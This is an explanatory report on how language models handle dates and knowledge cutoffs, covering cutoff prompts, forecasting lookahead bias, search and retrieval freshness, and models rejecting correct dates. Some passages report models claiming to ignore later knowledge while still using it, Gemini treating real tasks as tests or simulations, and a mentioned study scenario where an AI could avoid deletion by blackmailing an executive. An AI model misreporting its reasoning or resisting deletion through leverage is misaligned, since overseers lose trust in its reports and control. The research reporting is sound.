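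The switch in tense at 2029 was also far from perfect. The researchers scored how closely the verb probabilities fitted a perfect change from past to non-past at the target year. A perfect fit scores 0, and a model that gave both tenses equal probability in every year would score about 0.69. The prompted models scored 0.57 and 0.91, compared with 0.09 after the weight edit for tense. The score covers every year up to 2250, so uncertainty about the distant future may explain much of the poor fit.

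### Whether verb tense predicts mistakes

Most people who worry about dates care more about wrong facts and missed deadlines than about verb tense. Two further tests by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that the tense a model uses doesn't indicate which year's facts it gives, so tense is probably not a useful warning sign.

In one test, OLMo2 models were asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models' verbs switched tense around 2023, but only 4% of their answers were correct as of 2023, and 81% were correct for an earlier year. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time. The year implied by a model's verb tenses can therefore match its cutoff even when its answers are years out of date.

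The other test replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff, but the models still favoured past verbs. Verb tense switches neatly around the cutoff when the prompt contains a year, but not when it names an event that implies one.

So a model with a correct tense-implied year may still give outdated facts, and it may calculate a deadline correctly even if that year stays at 2023. The tense-implied year is probably most directly useful for predicting wording errors, such as a news summary that describes last year's conference as upcoming, though the researchers didn't test longer writing of this kind.

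In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) studied a more practical task, economic forecasting. They gave three large open-weight models the same economic statistics with different dates. In one pair of prompts, US interest rates were 3.0%, growth was 3.6% and inflation was 3.5%. Both prompts told the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except these statistics. One gave today's date as 15 May 2005 and the other as 15 February 2030, and each asked for the interest rate a year later.

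A model that followed the instruction should have produced the same range of forecasts for both dates. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per prompt and repeated the comparison for 80 quarterly dates. None of the three models passed, because the date changed their forecasts even though the question didn't ask about it.

The most likely explanation is that a real date leads the model to use what it learned about that period. One model, Kimi K2, claimed to rely only on information up to May 2002 and correctly forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, though a single match could be luck. Eliseev and Seleznev also mention that a model might instead take today's date as the cutoff, or react to particular years for unexpected reasons.

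They also compared dates that were all later than the training data, up to 2035. With a few exceptions, the forecasts differed much less between these dates than between a real past date and a fake future one. If their explanation is right, a date affects this kind of task most when the model has stored knowledge about that time, and it has none for dates after the cutoff.

### Telling a model that its knowledge ends earlier

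The forecasting prompts also contained a cutoff line, which the models apparently didn't fully follow. Several groups have studied such lines by stating a cutoff earlier than the real one and checking whether later knowledge still affects the answers. They mainly want to test forecasting on past events without the model using stored knowledge of the outcome, but their results also show how well a cutoff line controls the use of that knowledge.

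Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that they must assume they had learned nothing later. The researchers tested the models on three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct facts | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
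| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| Things that a later event changed | When are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The figure for word meanings probably overstates the effect, because any answer that was relatively closer to the old meaning than the model's normal answer counted as a success, however small the change.

The Olympics question shows why the last kind is so hard. In 2018, Tokyo was due to host the Games in 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed them until 2021, and a model trained on later text has learned the 2021 date. To answer as of 2018, the model has to recognise that this date resulted from the pandemic and return to the original plan. The cutoff line is an instruction to ignore later events, but none is named in the question. A question about the pandemic itself would be easier, because the event to ignore would be named.

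Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with roughly 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. A reasoning model can infer that the next Olympics was due in 2020 because they normally take place every four years. The gap was small on direct facts, which require little inference.

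### Prompts that make the model recall its cutoff

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that it helps to prompt the model to write one sentence before answering. In "self-recall", the sentence states the model's cutoff. In "question-recall", it gives relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table shows how often each model chose the correct earlier answer when a later event had changed the outcome.

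| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | With self-recall | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

The combined prompt raised success on direct facts from 68.1% to 80.3% for Llama and from 64.7% to 74.3% for GPT-4o, but lowered it slightly for gpt-oss-120b. The prompt made little difference on word meanings.

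Asking the models to think step by step lowered the scores, and halved GPT-4o's. Asai and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning brings in facts from after the cutoff. In one of their examples, the cutoff was 2005 and the question was when YouTube launched its Partner Program. When asked to think step by step, the model recounted the launch in 2007 and chose that year. With self-recall, it chose "Never launched", the correct answer for that cutoff. The lower scores seem to conflict with the success of reasoning models in the earlier study, but a model trained to reason may be better at checking its draft against the instructions than one that is only asked for steps.

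The success rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same cutoff instruction, GPT-4o avoided the later answer 14.4% of the time in the study by Gao and colleagues and 56.7% in the one by Asai and colleagues. The second study kept only questions that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff. It also offered four choices instead of two, so a random guess would avoid the later answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. The 19.2% average therefore applies to one set of questions and may not hold for others.

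In a further test, Llama had to say whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, given a stated cutoff zero to nine years before the event. The combined prompt raised success from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no" under these cutoffs, so a model that had just become more likely to say "no" would also have improved. A fairer test would include events from before the cutoff as well.

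A model can answer correctly for a supplied cutoff and still clearly show later knowledge. One model, given a cutoff at the end of 2020, was asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. Its step-by-step response described the vote of June 2021, stated that it had no information from after 2020, and answered "no", which was scored as a success.

### Later knowledge still affects forecasts

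A model can avoid mentioning later events and still benefit from knowing them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested for this with 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some resolved before all nine models' cutoffs and the rest after. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If this instruction had worked, the models should have performed about equally well on both groups.

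The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50% gives a score of 0.25. The cutoff instruction reduced the models' advantage on the older questions by 48%. The reduction was 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because the training data contains so much about elections and wars.

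The newer questions do not seem to have been much harder than the older ones, since human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two groups. The models' scores also differed in line with their knowledge cutoffs. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose knowledge ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. Their scores were similar on questions later than both cutoffs.

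Reasoning models kept a larger advantage than the others, with a gap of 0.086 against 0.064, even though nearly 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. This weakens the case for relying on them to respect a stated cutoff. They may succeed on questions like the Olympics one by working out what people would have expected at the time, which is possible when there was an obvious plan. Most forecasting questions have no such plan, and a probability can shift slightly towards the known outcome without any visible sign. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, and that the two goals conflict here.

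*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, and that telling them to respect a historical boundary didn't prevent it.

Researchers who need a model with no later knowledge can train one on older text instead. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models trained from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from before a given year. The model with data up to 2020 became steadily worse at predicting text from later years, as expected if it had seen none. The drawback is lower quality, because models of this type are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones, as Eliseev and Seleznev point out.

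### What a cutoff line does to stored knowledge

A cutoff line changes which parts of the model's stored knowledge appear in the answer, but it doesn't erase any of that knowledge, because the weights stay the same. It works best when a question asks directly about something later than the cutoff. It works less well when the later event has changed the answer to some other question, and worst when even a small influence on a probability matters.

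Failures to suppress knowledge matter little when a developer states the model's real cutoff, because the model then has nothing to suppress. But stating the cutoff doesn't give the model the facts it lacks.

Stating a cutoff that is much too early is riskier, because the model may withhold current facts it knows. This could explain the conflicting user reports about GPT-5.4 and its June 2024 cutoff. However, the experiments used much stricter wording than an ordinary system prompt. The model can still mention something from March if it is told "your knowledge is reliable up to January", but not if it is told "your memory ends in January". None of these studies compared the two wordings, but the softer one is more accurate and probably leads the model to withhold less of what it has learned.

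## Supplying fresh sources through search and retrieval

Retrieval can supply the recent facts that a date or cutoff line can't. The application or the model can search the web or a private collection of documents.

Suppose a user asks on 1 October 2026 who a country's finance minister is. A new minister took office on 1 September, but the model's knowledge ends in January, so it has learned only the previous minister's name. The system can make a date error at any of the steps needed for a correct answer: deciding to search, writing a suitable query, ranking pages about the new appointment above older ones, reading the pages correctly and attaching the right date to the answer.

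### How much search helps

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers never change, change over several years or change within about a year, plus some questions with a false premise. In an early measurement on 26 April 2023, they tested GPT-4 on 500 of these questions. The model had the current date but no knowledge from after 2021. It scored 28.6% under strict grading, which fails any answer containing a false or outdated statement.

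Their method, FreshPrompt, sends the question to Google and puts ten results in the prompt, sorted from oldest to newest, along with five worked examples of how to reason from such results. This raised GPT-4's score to 75.6%. They also tested simpler versions of the method, which helps show how much each part contributed to the gain.

| What GPT-4 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 28.6% |
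| Worked examples and bare text snippets in random order | 72.4% |
| The same, with snippets sorted from oldest to newest | 74.8% |
| The same, with the source, date and title beside each snippet | 75.6% |

Search results and worked examples account for 43.8 points of the 47-point gain. Sorting the results by date added 2.4 points, and labelling the sources added 0.8, or four questions out of 500. Google's own order did almost as well as sorting by date, at 74.0%. The number of results mattered more than their order: GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen.

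The strict grading makes search look somewhat more useful than it was, because it also fails correct main answers that include an outdated detail. When the graders judged only the main answer, search raised the score from 46.4% to 77.8%.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 144 difficult questions about fast-changing facts, taken from FreshQA and two later benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, with each model set to reason at length.

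| Model | Without search | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |

These scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot gets an everyday question wrong, because 64 of the 144 questions come from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. On the 49 FreshQA questions, search raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.4% to 85.7%.

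The choice of search tool can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but its score fell to 41.0% with Tavily, a search service for AI applications, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B improved with every tool the researchers tried. GPT-5.4's score had more room to fall because the model probably knew many of the answers already. Its documented cutoff is August 2025, and only 21 of the questions refer to 2026. Even a mediocre search tool is more useful for facts from after the cutoff.

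To trace the source of each wrong answer, Hu and colleagues also checked whether the search had found the necessary information. They then reran the model with only the right pages and, if it succeeded, again with those pages mixed with the others. Nearly 89% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved misusing evidence that was in the prompt. A bad query or missing page contributed to 28% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23% of Gemini's, and some failures involved both kinds of error. These shares are rough, because the published statistics imply samples of only 18 and 26 failures, but they suggest that good models now have more trouble using the evidence in search results than finding it.

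### Deciding to search

Chatbots don't search for every question. Search uses computing resources and adds delay, so an automatic system decides when a search is worthwhile, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. The finance minister question is hard for these systems because the model already has an answer and nothing in the question's wording shows that the correct answer changed a month ago.

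On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That month, WIRED asked several chatbots about the capture, and the Tow Center later repeated the question with ChatGPT. The news site Republic World (2026) ran a separate test with a simpler question, whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro.

| Test | System | Had it searched? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, within hours of the raid | ChatGPT | Not confirmed | Denied the invasion and the capture |
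| WIRED | Perplexity | Not confirmed | Denied the capture |
| Tow Center, 5 January | ChatGPT | Yes | Correct |
| Republic World, page updated 5 January | Gemini, Grok and Perplexity | Cited several sources | Confirmed the capture |
| Republic World | ChatGPT | Used news reports and social media posts | Treated the reports as speculative |

WIRED described the false denials as expected behaviour, given the models' cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagreed, because ChatGPT answered correctly two days later and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. It attributed the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search, and called the failure to search a product defect. CJR's explanation seems more useful, since a cutoff can't explain why the answer changed. However, there were fewer reports to find in the first hours, and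 a handful of questions can't show how often chatbots make this mistake.

Perplexity's spokesperson gave WIRED another explanation, that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to it, which could have led to an answer from old data. If so, questions about unusual events are especially prone to this error because they resemble hoaxes.

In the last row of the table, ChatGPT had current reports but still treated them as doubtful, so a rule that forces a search would not have helped.

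When a model makes an error because it didn't search, the remedy is a rule that decides when to search by the kind of question rather than by the model's confidence. FreshQA's results suggest how broadly the rule should apply.

| Kind of question | GPT-4 without search | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes within about a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Answer changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
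| Answer never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |

The largest gain was on facts that change every few years, such as who holds many public offices. A search rule that covers only "news" would miss these, but the rule in the system prompt template covers them because it applies to anything that may have changed. The template's line against denying events from memory also matters here, because WIRED's question mentioned the capture, and that alone should have triggered a search.

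A developer can go further and have the application search before it calls the model, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to search. This suits a product where most questions concern current facts, such as an assistant for a company's price list. It is wasteful in a general chatbot, and GPT-5.4's results with outside search tools show that an unnecessary search can also reduce accuracy.

### Writing the query

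Once the system decides to search, the model turns the question into a query. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 may write "finance minister 2025", because that is the latest year it has read much about. The search engine then returns pages from 2025 that all name the former minister, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look well supported.

Hu and colleagues list a wrong date in the query as an example of an error that misdirects a search, but they don't count such errors separately. Their test may also have made these errors rarer than usual, because the prompt for 113 of the 144 questions stated the year the answer should apply to and told the model to read words like "current" and "latest" as referring to that year.

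The remedy is to repeat the supplied date in the instructions for the search tool. Some applications use a separate model call to write the query, and that call doesn't see the main system prompt, so the date has to be in its prompt too. For example:

```
Today is {date}. For questions about the present, leave the year out
of the query or use {year}. Use an earlier year only if the user
asks about one.
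```

A search query often works better without the year. A minister who took office in 2024 may still hold the job in 2026, but the best page about the appointment may not mention 2026. In the first days of January, a query that includes the new year will find very little.

FreshPrompt avoids the problem by sending the user's question to Google unchanged. But it searches only once per question, and a question such as "how old is the current finance minister?" may need two searches. GPT-4 with FreshPrompt scored 81.3% on questions that needed one step of reasoning and 66.7% on those that needed several, although without search it had done about equally badly on both. Vu and colleagues suggest splitting multi-step questions into several searches, but a model would then have to write the queries, which brings the problem back.

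The application can also check the query in code. If the query contains a past year that isn't in the user's message, the application can run it again without the year and pass on both sets of results. This keeps the original results in case the user asked about "last year" and the model worked out the year correctly.

### Ranking the results

Search systems for private document collections often convert the question and each passage into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and score each passage by how closely its embedding points in the same direction as the question's. Passages on the same subject as the question score high whether or not they are still true. A long profile of the former finance minister may therefore outrank a short report that someone else has taken over.

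In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often outdated text appears among the top search results. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, found facts that had changed and wrote 96,124 questions about them. They then built a search engine over both the old and new versions of the articles. Its top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%. The search engine was good at finding the right subject, but it was about as likely to return outdated answers as current ones.

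A common remedy is to reduce each page's score as it gets older:

score = similarity × (1/2)^(age / half-life)

The half-life is the time a page takes to lose half its score. With a half-life of 180 days, a page published today keeps its full score, one from 180 days ago keeps half, and one from 360 days ago keeps a quarter.

Suppose the profile of the former finance minister has a similarity of 0.90 and is 360 days old, while the report of the new appointment has a similarity of 0.72 and is 30 days old. The profile ranks first on similarity alone. The discount lowers its score to 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.23 and the report's to 0.72 × 0.89 = 0.64, so the report then ranks first.

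The exact half-life doesn't matter much in this case. The report's similarity is 80% of the profile's, so the report ranks higher if being 330 days older lowers the profile's score by more than a fifth, which happens with any half-life under about 1,025 days.

Some systems add similarity and the age discount instead of multiplying them. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025), for example, describes a score that weights similarity at 0.7 and the age discount at 0.3, with a default half-life of 14 days. Adding penalizes old pages less, because even a very old page keeps 70% of its similarity. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) recommends multiplying where freshness is essential and adding where it is a mild preference.

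### When an age discount does harm

Now suppose the user asks who was finance minister in March 2020. The best source is a news report from that month, about 2,400 days old. The table compares it with the report of the new appointment, again with invented similarities and a half-life of 180 days. The last column adds the two quantities with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Question | Page | Similarity | Age in days | Multiplied score | Added score |
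|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the minister now? | Profile of former minister | 0.90 | 360 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Who is the minister now? | Report of new appointment | 0.72 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Who was the minister in March 2020? | Report from March 2020 | 0.95 | 2,400 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |
| Who was the minister in March 2020? | Report of new appointment | 0.60 | 30 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Multiplying reduces the score of the right page to almost nothing. Adding leaves the two pages close together, but the wrong one still wins.

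Discounting older pages can also hide ones that are still correct. If a minister took office four years ago, last week's speculation about a successor will outrank the announcement of the appointment.

Ouyang and colleagues measured this trade-off with a discount of a slightly different shape. It cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. Fetching 50 results raised the share with a current document to 83%, but also raised the share with an outdated one to 65%. A discount alone therefore won't remove every outdated page, and the model will still have to deal with some.

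The system can limit the harm by applying the discount only to questions about the present. For a question about March 2020, it can instead exclude pages published after that month. This removes the new appointment from the results, but it also removes later histories and corrections. A filter for recent pages can exclude useful older ones. If it covers only the last 30 days and the minister took office two months ago, it excludes the announcement.

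The half-life can also depend on the kind of fact. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a cancer patient's medical records, where the old and new treatments match a question about the patient's current status equally well (a similarity of 0.8 each). The system gives treatments a "shelf life" of 98 days, equivalent to a half-life of about 68 days, so the new treatment, recorded 10 days earlier, keeps 90% of its score. A genetic test result should lose almost none of its score, because it doesn't change. By the same reasoning, a company could use a half-life of weeks for its prices and years for its office addresses. A single setting, such as the 30 days that the AI assistant OpenClaw uses according to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, will be wrong for either the prices or the addresses.

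Three practical mistakes can undo all this:

- The system may apply the discount too late. Many systems first select a small number of pages by similarity and then rerank only those. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* warns that on varied collections the newest relevant page is often not among them, so no discount can bring it back. Its own freshness test ranked the whole collection.
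- The system may count age from the wrong day. In tianpan.co's *The Five Definitions of 'Now' Inside Your LLM Prompt*, a blog post without measurements, the retrieval software reads its own clock while the prompt contains a date from elsewhere. If a request waits in a queue for three days, the two disagree about what is recent. The post recommends passing one explicit date to both.
- The system may use the wrong date for the page. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested a method that sorts documents by when the system stored them. If a company imports its archive again, every old document then looks new.

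### Reading the results

The prompt now contains the old profile, which calls someone "the current finance minister", and the report that names a successor. "Current" in the profile means current when its author wrote it. If the prompt doesn't show when that was, the model has to guess which page is newer.

The remedy is to show the publication date beside each source and to explain how to interpret words that depend on it. FreshPrompt lists each result's source, date, title and text in a fixed order. A developer could use something like this:

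```
Today is {date}.

Source: {website}
Published: {date}
Title: {title}
Text: {passage}

Words such as "current", "now" and "next month" in a source refer to
the time when it was written.
```

Dates alone don't solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues gave models the current date, showed when each document last changed and told them to prefer the most current information, but one outdated passage still made their answers considerably worse. In the table, each model's remaining replies were admissions that it didn't know.

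| Model | Correct, with one current and two irrelevant passages | Correct, with an outdated passage added | Change in false or misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% to 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% to 19.9% |

The models gave false answers more often when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing relevant. They tended to say they were unsure when they had no relevant passage, but an outdated one gave them a definite answer to repeat.

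The order of the passages had a large effect, but the better order depended on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%. FreshPrompt puts the newest result last, which slightly helped GPT-4 and would suit Qwen but not Llama. Developers can easily try both orders on their own model.

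Outdated pages seem to affect newer models less. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with fixed sets of pages, so that changes in the search results couldn't affect the outcome. It answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with only the right pages, and 64.6% when the set also included outdated ones. This drop of about 6 points is half that of Llama 3.1 70B in the earlier study, though the questions were different.

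Other kinds of misleading page did more harm. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when some of the pages were recent but about a slightly different question. If the question is about the country's finance minister, such a page might be a report from last week about one of its regional finance ministers, and a model that simply trusts the newest page would answer incorrectly.

Accuracy fell further, to 43.1%, when the set also included fabricated claims and old pages with new publication dates, as happens when a website republishes an old article to attract readers. It fell to 34.0% when the web addresses were also hidden. The researchers didn't test republished pages alone, so we can't tell how much of this drop those pages caused.

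These models do use dates. When the researchers swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Showing dates therefore helps only if they are right. Many web pages display the date of their last edit, or today's date, so a developer who controls the documents should store the original publication date and, if possible, the date when the fact took effect.

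Hu and colleagues also tried ranking the fixed sets of pages by a combination of similarity and age and giving the model only the top ones. When the set included outdated pages, GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.5% with this ranking and 64.6% when it read every page. So an age discount is most useful for finding the right page in a large collection, and a capable model gains little from the discount if that page is already in the prompt.

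A separate check of each page worked better against unreliable sources. A reasoning model first judged whether each page was relevant, met the question's exact requirements and seemed trustworthy, and only the pages that passed went to the answering model. On the sets with fabricated and republished pages, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. On sets without such pages, it made little difference or slightly lowered the score. For a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper's two tables give conflicting results on whether the check helped. The check is probably worth the extra processing on the open web, but not for a collection that the company maintains.

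### Answering with a date

The final error is attaching today's date to an old fact. In an example from tianpan.co, a support assistant quoted last quarter's price sheet and called it the latest pricing "as of today". The system prompt correctly gave the date of the answer, but the price sheet was months older.

The answer should therefore give the date of its source. For the finance minister, it could give the new minister's name, the start date of 1 September 2026 and the date of the report. If the newest page is from March, the answer should name the person who held the office in March and state that the search found nothing later. The developer can ask for this in the system prompt, and the application can check that any "as of" date in the answer matches the date of the cited page.

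An answer can state the date of its information and still make unsupported claims about later events. Perplexity's reply to WIRED said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", which CJR accepts was technically accurate. But the reply also said that he had not been captured and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Information from 2025 could not support either statement about January 2026. An instruction for this case might read: "If your newest source is older than the event the user describes, say that you cannot confirm it. Do not say that it did not happen."

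Saved answers can also go out of date. To save time and money, some applications keep the results of earlier searches and reuse them for similar questions. A user who asks about the finance minister on 1 October might then get an answer saved in August. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes reusing a result only if the new question is similar enough to the old one and the estimated chance that any of the source pages has changed since is below a set limit. A simpler method is to give each saved answer an expiry date, with an earlier date for answers about office holders and prices.

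## Why models reject a correct date, and what reduces it

A model can reject the correct date and current news even when both are in its prompt. In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. He wrote that it "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept inventing reasons why he must be trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and Google search results. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, apparently a copy of a TechCrunch report, the model replied that the uploads were AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

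Karpathy eventually realized that he had left the search tool off. The model had rejected the pages he pasted in, but once he turned search on, it found the same news itself, apologized and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

Karpathy suspected that Google had given him an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an older date, it partly caused the refusal, because the model's training favours the developer's text over a user's claim.

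### Refusal, fiction and old facts

Open refusal to accept a correct date is the easiest outcome to notice. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer saw that the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and told it that the date was 3 April 2025. The model's reasoning then listed four explanations: a typo, a sincere mistake, a test, or a computer with the wrong date. It didn't include the possibility that the user was right. The model answered that, according to its "internal system clock", it was 3 April 2024. It has no such clock, so it probably took the day and month from the conversation and the year from its training.

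A model can also accept the date as part of a fiction, which is harder to notice because the answer may look normal. Google shows users a summary of the reasoning Gemini writes before it answers. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War and got the correct answer, Pete Hegseth. But according to the reasoning summary, the search results, with their 2026 dates and references to a second Trump term, suggested "alternate reality or satire".

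The same user asked about the vice president hosting an episode of a talk show. This time the summary described the search results as "almost certainly simulated". The prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, which should have corrected the model's assumption about the date, but the summary cited it as further evidence of a simulation. The model then decided to answer as if the results were real. The user found that its answers were nearly always reasonable, but that it spent a lot of time and text working out which hypothetical scenario it was in.

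Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, had a similar experience when she asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction and doubted that GPT-5 existed, although OpenAI had released it three months earlier. It then returned the edits she wanted without mentioning any of this.

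Treating real work as fiction could also lead a model to make things up. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user described moving a website to a new format with Google's coding tool Antigravity. The model offered to add links supporting statements about a war, but none of the links worked. When the user asked about this, the model replied that it took 2026 to be in the future. Google's ordinary chatbot gave the same user several good links. One report can't show that the date error caused the invented links, since models also make up links for other reasons.

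The third outcome is that a model accepts a new fact when asked about it but uses the old one everywhere else. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) measured this with pairs of questions about the same event, such as the death of the British computer scientist Tony Hoare on 5 March 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect one was a request for a few veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book.

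All the events happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model named the person every time with search off. If the model then left the person out with search on, its search had probably turned up the death.

With high reasoning effort, nearly every system Phukan and colleagues tested answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. Accuracy on the indirect questions was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points with high effort and 40.5 points with low effort. For people who had left office, the median differences were 15.0 points with high effort and 18.7 with low effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more often because officeholders change routinely.

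In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, more than 75% of the errors about deaths occurred because the model never searched to check whether its assumption was still true. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of the indirect questions about deaths, compared with under 8% for the other models.

These models didn't reject any evidence, so telling them to trust the date more probably wouldn't help. A developer could instead add a step in which the model lists the people, places and products it is about to recommend and checks each one. The high scores on direct questions suggest this would catch many of the errors.

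### Reports from other developers' models

Like Gemini, ChatGPT has openly rejected correct information. It denied Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026 and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media might have confused the user. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make the same mistake. CJR warns that such confident denials could persuade users that someone has manipulated them.

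Most of the complaints about dates themselves concern Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. They come from individual users, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. It is unclear whether Google's newer models still behave this way, because the Antigravity report doesn't give the model's version.

### Possible causes

People outside Google can't inspect Gemini's training, so most explanations for its behaviour are conjecture. The best-supported one is that models learn a default year. Fine-tuning makes a model much more confident about the year, and the years in the fine-tuning examples contribute to this. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied gave their answer for the current year a probability of about 6% on average. Fine-tuning raised this to 60.0% for the smaller model and 52.5% for the larger one. When the researchers trained the smaller model themselves,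 removing all years from the examples lowered the probability from 47.5% to 19.0%.

A default year can't fully explain refusal. When the system prompt gave the current year as 2223, the smaller OLMo2 model repeated 2223 despite its default of 2023. One difference is that Gemini, in its written reasoning, compares the user's date with its own assumption and looks for an explanation of the mismatch. That step may be why it rejects a correct date, but nobody has shown this for Gemini.

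Blair suggested that Gemini 3 may also reject correct dates because Google trained it so heavily on tests that it now treats ordinary requests as tests. When she asked it during a casual coding task how likely the task was to be an evaluation, it gave answers between 10% and 65%. These figures may not reflect anything that affects its behaviour, because a model can produce a number without calculating it.

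Ordinary training data could have a similar effect. If a model's data ends in January 2025, everything in it about 2026 is a forecast, a plan or a piece of fiction. The model may learn that text set in 2026 doesn't describe real events. This would fit another of Gemini 3's reasoning summaries, which described GPT-5.2 as a speculative model. This explanation is also conjecture, and a proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included text about dates after the cutoff.

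Research at Google DeepMind shows that Gemini often takes staged situations for puzzles or simulations. The team gave it three sets of invented tasks, including one in which an AI system could avoid deletion by blackmailing a company executive. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded what kind of situation Gemini described. The team thinks Gemini may be unusually inclined to interpret contrived settings as puzzles or role-play. But these settings really were contrived, and their details were much stranger than a late date. The study didn't establish which part of Gemini's training caused the tendency.

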